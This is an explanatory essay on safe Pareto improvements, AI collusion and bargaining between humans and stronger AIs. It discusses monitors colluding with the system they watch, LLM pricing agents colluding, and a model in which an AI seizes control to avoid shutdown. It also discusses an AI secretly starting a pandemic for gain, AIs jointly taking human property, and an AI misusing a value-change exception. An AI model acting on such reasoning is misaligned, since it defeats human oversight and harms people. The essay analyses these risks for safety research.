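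Suppose the defaults clash and the two sets don't otherwise overlap. Each player can add to its set every outcome in which it gets anything from 1 to 3 and the other player gets exactly 1. The additions overlap at (1, 1), so neither player gets less than 1.

Player 1 risks little by making these additions because none of them gives player 2 more than it would get by conceding completely, so player 2 has no reason to bargain harder to reach them. If player 1 also added an outcome worth 1.5 to itself and 2.5 to player 2, player 2 could remove slot 1 from its own set and hold out for the 2.5. The additions must also depend on the other player's program. If player 1 accepted (1, 1) against everyone, the rule might choose it over an outcome player 1 prefers.

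DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players weakly prefer programs that make these additions. If the players choose such programs when they are indifferent, and are certain nobody will punish the additions, then both get at least the Pareto meet minimum when each plays what it considers best. The result doesn't require the players to have accurate beliefs about each other or a shared idea of fairness.

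They also prove that no outcome better than this minimum is guaranteed. Suppose the players renegotiate over many rounds, and every round must improve the outcome for both. Each player may believe that if it keeps making tiny concessions, the other will eventually offer it nearly everything it wants. If both believe this, both will do so and finish barely above the minimum. However small a margin above the minimum one chooses, some beliefs consistent with the assumptions leave both players within that margin.

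The value of the guarantee depends on how much worse conflict is than complete surrender. In Clifton's version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −10 and swerving alone gives −1. The Pareto meet minimum is (−1, −1), so the guarantee removes nine tenths of the loss from a crash. But when Row and Column divide a unit of computing time, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing, which is also what they get without a deal, so the guarantee is worth nothing to them. The case for SPIs is strongest for catastrophic conflicts and much weaker for negotiations where failure only means forgoing a gain.

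### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

An agent that knows conflict will do less damage has less reason to avoid it. In Clifton's game, a driver should go straight only if it thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. Suppose both drivers know that a crash will give them −1 instead of −10. If the other driver swerves with probability $p$, going straight is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ and swerving is worth $-(1-p) = p - 1$. Going straight is then never worse than swerving, and it is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

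If each driver had thought the other equally likely to swerve or go straight, both would have swerved under the original payoffs and got 0. With the softer crash, both go straight and get −1. So a change that is safe when everyone keeps the same strategy can leave everyone worse off if they change their strategies in response. A driver that gets used to going straight would also have more real crashes with drivers that haven't agreed to the softer crash.

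An agent that expects this will join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage others to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that might rule that out. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other agent hadn't joined. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other agent wouldn't join.

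An agent can meet the condition of participation independence and still demand more than it should. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource from everyone, whether or not they have joined, because it expects most of them to join. If it had known that a particular agent wouldn't join, it would have demanded only 50%. It treats everyone alike, but it demands more from everyone because it expects conflict to do little harm. The Center hasn't settled whether agents need to meet the stricter condition of foreknowledge independence.

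Surrogate goals have an advantage here if agents adopt them early enough. Bob's agent really dislikes burning money, so it has the same reason to avoid provoking a threat as before. Aliceland's instruction to treat a clash as a war has the same purpose. But if Bob decides what to demand before adding the surrogate goal, he will do so knowing that the threats can't hurt him.

Even an early surrogate goal might not be enough. Vojtech Kovarik's main objection to surrogate goals is that their usual framing is unrealistic. Oesterheld raises a related problem about people who expect to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. If they know that the AI will have a surrogate goal, they may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including decisions about how to train it. The Center's condition of foreknowledge independence is partly meant to address this. The condition is a precise statement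 of the problem, but it would be hard to verify that people would have made the same decisions for 20 years if they hadn't expected the AI to have a surrogate goal.

In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, players choose their programs independently, so one player's decision to join can't affect the other's demands. The Center wants to relax this and other assumptions. An agent might base its demands simply on whether the other agent uses SPIs, and bargain harder with those that do. The Center also thinks the program that secures the Pareto meet minimum needs reworking, because it offers its fallback to any agent willing to renegotiate, even one that the offer has made more aggressive. Making the offer conditional on the other agent's demands looks like a simple fix, but the Center hasn't yet confirmed that it works formally.

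### Better than which alternative?

Proving that a change is better than the default doesn't prove that it is better than an agent's other options. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for SPIs. In the desert example, he and Conitzer compare the SPI's new instructions with letting the commissions play the original game. But Aliceland could also publicly commit to demanding the desert with an army. If Bobbesia saw this and yielded, Aliceland would get 2, more than the 1 it expects from the new instructions if each commission demands a quarter of the time.

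Oesterheld suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal before deciding whether to commit to any demands. The goal would make conflict less harmful whatever the agent decided next, so the agent wouldn't have to compare the goal with every possible commitment. This gives agents a reason to adopt surrogate goals early, but it won't persuade one that has already made a commitment.

The approach of DiGiovanni and colleagues has no special default. Under their assumptions, a player can put any program inside a renegotiation program without expecting to do worse, even one that binds it to an aggressive demand. Aliceland could keep its commitment to demand the desert and still agree to a less destructive outcome if Bobbesia had made the same commitment. This closes most of the gap, but it relies on the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation.

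### Locking out the option by mistake

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center accepts that capable AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely" because AIs or people could make SPIs impossible before understanding them. An AI might hastily commit to a demand in a way that rules out later renegotiation. It might also remove others' reason to join, for example by raising its demands as soon as it expected conflict to do little damage. The Center adds that even if SPIs remain possible, agents might not use them until after a conflict has begun.

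A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. Keeping the risk that low depends on the AI correctly recognising what counts as a surrogate goal, since an AI that wanted different values for other reasons could misuse the exception.

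AI systems might adopt safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default because SPIs benefit everyone who uses them and don't require agreement about fairness. The main reason for doubt is timing. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other commitments, but commitment races reward agents for committing before they have thought things through. An AI could therefore recognize the value of an SPI only after binding itself to a strategy that rules one out.

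The Center has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, although it describes this evidence as anecdotal. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, fail to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help, or reject an SPI because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for these tests and a rough standard for what counts as a clear failure.

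Failures may be rare, and the Center is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. It also worries about overcorrecting, because training a model to be cautious about commitments in general could delay the commitments that an SPI requires.

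## Whose interests count in the improvement

An SPI protects only the agents that use it. If two shops' AI systems used one to end a price war, both shops would be at least as well off, but their customers would pay more. People could similarly end up worse off whenever AI systems improve rules among themselves. Even if the AI systems included people in the new rules, people might get very little, because a party that would lose a fight has little to bargain with.

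### Cooperation against outsiders

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that cooperation is by definition about making the agents in some system better off, and that it implies nothing about how agents outside it will fare. Schools don't let students cooperate during a test, and nobody wants criminals to cooperate more efficiently. Dafoe therefore calls cooperative skill a dual-use capability.

He still thinks that making AI systems better at cooperation would probably do more good than harm, even though it would help antisocial groups as well as prosocial ones. He compares it to trade. Two countries that start trading may each drop an earlier partner, but almost every country eventually finds a role in the world economy and benefits. He also thinks the bet is worth making because so much depends on global coordination.

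The comparison with trade assumes that those who lose a partner have something to offer a new one. Pigs and cows don't, and human cooperation has put enormous numbers of them in factory farms. Dafoe accepts this as a possible warning for people. If AI systems cooperate much better with each other than with humans, humans may lose their roles as trading partners and decision makers.

Collusion would also weaken some AI safety methods. Developers can have several AI systems watch another one, assuming the watchers won't coordinate with it. If each of three watchers independently misses a bad action one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they collude with the system they watch, adding more watchers doesn't help. Dafoe considers this probably one of the biggest downsides of research on cooperative AI. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI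 agents had coordinated in an attack on an outside company.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Researchers have studied collusion most closely in pricing. Suppose two sellers make a product for $4 a unit and split the market equally. Eighty customers would each pay up to $10 for one unit, and another 20 would pay up to $7. Competition keeps the price at $5, but the sellers could both charge $9.

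| | Price of $5 | Price of $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 100 | 80 |
| Sellers' total profit | $100 | $400 |
| Customers' total gain | $440 | $80 |
| Everyone's total gain | $540 | $480 |

The higher price is a Pareto improvement for the two sellers, who gain $300 between them. The customers lose $360, more than the sellers could repay out of their gain, so the change fails even the looser Kaldor-Hicks test.

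Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms can reach such prices when they compete repeatedly, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates what each action will earn in each situation and updates those estimates by trial and error. Fish and colleagues later tested whether language models would do the same without instructions to collude, and claim to be the first to do so experimentally. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents do collude under many different prompts, and may start colluding faster than reinforcement learners such as Q-learning.

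*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also gives a reason why this might be less common in real markets. In its model, collusion is harder when sellers differ in patience, because the less patient one has more to gain by undercutting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, if a seller values each round at only 0.4 of the one before, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worth 3.33 to it and defecting is worth 3.67, so it will defect however patient its partner is. Customers may therefore be safer when competing sellers use different AI systems, although similarity between AIs often helps them escape a dilemma of their own.

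Customers who send an AI to shop for them can lose too. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which online platforms and their sellers independently learn complementary strategies that together exploit the biases of language models that shop for consumers. The consumers lose money although nobody has made an agreement that a regulator could find.

### A settlement with a much stronger AI

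Those who take part in the bargaining can still do badly. In Powell's example, two countries could avoid a war by settling, but the weaker one could expect only 30% of the territory.

Now suppose that one side is an AI far stronger than the humans it faces. It would win everything with probability 0.99 and lose 0.005 by fighting, while humans would lose 0.05. With the total at stake set to 1, the expected payoffs from war are

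$$\text{AI: } 0.99 - 0.005 = 0.985, \qquad \text{humans: } 0.01 - 0.05 = -0.04.$$

If a settlement gives humans a share $h$, the AI gets $1-h$ and accepts only if that is at least 0.985, so $h$ can be at most 0.015. Humans would prefer any share, even zero, to a war that leaves them at −0.04. Some settlements are therefore better for both sides than war, but they all leave humans with 1.5% or less.

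Humans might get even less. The Nash solution gives them nothing, because it maximises $(h + 0.04)(0.015 - h)$, which is highest at $h = 0$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 0.3%. Both solutions count avoiding war as a large gain that humans have already received. The most humans can get is their chance of winning plus the AI's loss from fighting, or 0.01 + 0.005. This limit rises if war would hurt the AI more, but not if it would hurt humans more.

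Whether the settlement is an improvement depends on the baseline. A split of 98.5% to 1.5% leaves both sides better off than war would, but if the baseline is a world in which humans control nearly everything, it takes almost all of that from them. An extortionist's demand has the same structure, since paying is better for both sides than the attack it prevents. The more damage the AI can threaten, the worse a deal can be for humans and still count as an improvement.

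A small share could still be worth a lot. If AI made the total 100 times as large as everything people have today, 1.5% of it would be one and a half times what they have now. But the share the AI would concede could also shrink. Suppose that by then humans had only a one in 10,000 chance of winning a war, and the AI would still lose 0.005 of today's total by fighting. It would then concede at most 0.015 of today's total, even though the new total would be 100 times as large. Goldstein restricts his analysis of war between AI and humanity to AIs with roughly human-level power, because the stronger side loses less from war as the gap widens and so has less reason to bargain.

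### Making peace worth more than war

One response is to change the rules while the two sides are still closely matched. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and misaligned AGIs (those with goals people don't want them to have) are in a Prisoner's Dilemma by default. Each side can try to disable the other permanently or leave it alone. Their payoffs, in thousands and with humans first, are these:

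| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be harmed would do little to change this. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, explains that humans under pressure could abandon a burdensome promise of peace, and that a slight shift in the balance of power could end cooperation.

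Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue over certain harms. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research organisation, they point out that corporations and countries already have such rights. People and AIs could then make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains would far exceed what either side could win by fighting.

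A small change to the table shows what this could achieve. Suppose trade raises the long-run value of mutual peace from 3 to $V$. Once $V$ is more than 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking is still the best reply to an attack, since it gives 1 instead of 0, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has become a Stag Hunt. A side that thinks the other will stay peaceful with probability $q$ should do so too if

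$$qV > 5q + (1-q), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{1}{V-4}.$$

Each side needs to be more than 50% confident in the other at $V = 6$, but 10% is enough at $V = 14$. Peace requires less trust as trade becomes more valuable, though trade doesn't guarantee it.

Trade would also let humans get better terms from the much stronger AI. If peaceful trade added 0.2 to the total and war would end that trade, the AI would still get 0.985 from war, but a settlement could now leave humans up to 0.215. That advantage lasts only while the AI needs something from humans. A party better at everything can still gain by trading with a weaker one, but the weaker one may earn very little. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work with 50 cents' worth of computing, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than 50 cents for that hour. People who owned land or shares could be much better off if AIs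 respected their ownership.

### Would a misaligned AI obey the law?

An AI that wants only paperclips could have good reason to respect property. If it is about as capable as a person, stealing metal would risk getting it caught and deactivated, but it could buy metal openly if the law let it own money. Much later, when AIs run most of the economy, humans might be too weak to punish it. But they would also matter less to its plans, much as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone else's goals today, so it could have little reason to attack them even if it didn't care about them.

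But the AI can combine trade with crime. Owning property gets it more paperclips than owning none, but owning property and secretly starting a pandemic might get it more still, since it can't fall ill. It would have to weigh the gain against the chance of being caught. Most people never make such calculations, because they want to fit in and have the respect of others. A society of agents that obey the law only when it benefits them would need much stronger enforcement, and the enforcers would also obey only when it benefited them.

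Ordinary bargaining doesn't remove this danger. An AI might gain from secretly starting a pandemic but be unable to threaten one openly, so people would have no chance to pay it not to. If an AI did make an open threat and people paid, another AI could make the same threat the next day.

AIs that don't care about people could agree among themselves to take everything people own. For the AIs, this would be a Pareto improvement if the gains exceeded the losses from the fight and they divided the gains so that none of them ended up worse off. Good cooperative skills would make such a plan easier to carry out.

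### Why peace might fail anyway

Goldstein sees reasons to expect war even when a deal would suit both sides. In the example of the stronger AI, the two sides' losses from war add up to 0.055, so no deal is possible if they overestimate their chances of winning by a combined total of more than 5.5 percentage points. If humans thought they had a 7% chance of winning instead of 1%, they would expect 0.02 from war and reject the AI's best possible offer of 0.015. Such mistakes would be easy to make. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. Some leaders may also assume that AIs can never be more than obedient tools, and therefore that humans would certainly win.

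The other danger is that AI will keep getting stronger, which makes its promises about the future hard to trust. Suppose each side can get part of 1 unit this year and part of another next year, and a war this year would settle both. The AI has a 30% chance of winning now and will have a 99% chance next year, with the same losses from fighting as before. If humans fight now, they expect

$$0.7 \times 2 - 0.05 = 1.35.$$

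If they wait, they can get at most this year's whole unit and 0.015 next year. So they attack, although a binding agreement to give them 1.4 of the two units would have been better for both sides. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. He warns that an AI's right to improve itself and an off-switch would be especially hard to negotiate, because any compromise on either would change the balance of power.

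Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches an even bleaker conclusion. In his model, an AI earns one unit of reward in each period, and humans shut it down with probability $p$ per period. It values each period at $\gamma$ times the one before. It can end the risk of shutdown by seizing control, which costs it $C$ units. This is worthwhile if

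$$C < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.01$, the AI would give up to 48.75 periods of reward to seize control. Saklakov argues that peace can be stable only if the AI would lose by seizing control, because humans who expected a takeover would shut it down first.

Some of the pessimism comes from the model's assumptions that an attempted takeover always succeeds and that the two sides cannot settle. If attempts could fail and failure led to immediate shutdown, the same AI would need about a 51% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, even if seizing control had no other downside. People could also weaken its motive by shutting it down less often. At $p = 0.001$, it would give up only about 8 periods of reward to take over. This supports giving AIs some legal security, although humans would then have less protection against an AI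 that turned out to be dangerous.

The model may also understate the danger, because the AI's reward is the same before and after it takes control, but in the war example it would gain nearly everything humans own.

### Voluntary deals that go badly

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues for bringing AIs into the system of voluntary cooperation that people already use. It argues that civilisation works well for people because it increasingly favours deals that leave each party better off by its own standards. It proposes having many AIs and human institutions limit one another, as the branches of the US government do, instead of trying to build one dominant AI with the right values. If every participant is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in maintaining a system that lets it benefit from the others' work.

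Judging improvements by each party's own preferences would let humans and AIs cooperate without agreeing on what is valuable, but voluntary deals can harm people who misjudge them. Suppose a woman owns land that she thinks is worth $60,000, and an AI knows it will soon be worth $200,000. If she sells it to the AI for $80,000, she believes she has gained $20,000, but she has lost $120,000. The sale was a Pareto improvement by the preferences she acted on, but not by those she would have had with better information.

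A ban on lying wouldn't have helped her, since the AI didn't need to lie. A rule allowing only trades that were really good for people would require someone to work out which trades those were. Working that out is a large part of the problem of giving AIs human values, which voluntary cooperation was supposed to avoid. She could have used her own AI adviser, but it would have had to be loyal and at least as well informed as the buyer. Affonso's work on shopping agents shows that sellers can also learn to exploit an adviser's weaknesses.

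### Protecting people to protect the rules

AIs that no longer needed humans might still protect them under their rules, because breaking the rules for one group could make everyone's protection less secure. An AI that saw others seize human property might worry that it would be next, especially if it expected newer AIs to overtake it. People have a similar reason to protect the elderly, since most expect to grow old.

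Suppose AIs would gain $g$ by taking everything humans own, and their rules with each other are worth $V$ to them. If taking human property would raise the chance that those rules collapsed by $r$, self-interested AIs should leave it alone when

$$rV > g.$$

If humans owned 1.5% of everything and the AIs' rules protected the other 98.5%, $r$ would only need to be slightly more than 1.5%. Human poverty would offer some protection, because there would be less to gain by breaking the rules.

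But $r$ might be almost zero. AIs could adopt a rule that openly protected only AIs, and then no AI would have reason to feel threatened when other AIs took human property. People have long had secure property rights among themselves while owning and killing animals, without fearing the same treatment. Excluding humans might unsettle AIs more, because humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and sign contracts. Even so, AIs could easily tell a human from a computer program.

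Goldstein's account of how countries limit wars adds to this concern, because many of the limits depend on each side having something similar to lose. One country spares another's cities partly so that its own will be spared, but AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return. He suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by designing AIs to resemble humans or giving them a territory of their own.

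AIs would protect humans to protect their own rules only if it were hard to take human property without threatening AI property. That might be true if people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and relied on the same courts and property records. AIs would also have to be too weak to do without the rules, and believe that they might one day be the weaker party. An AI confident of staying more powerful than humans would lack the uncertainty that, in Buchanan and Tullock's argument, makes people willing to accept general rules.
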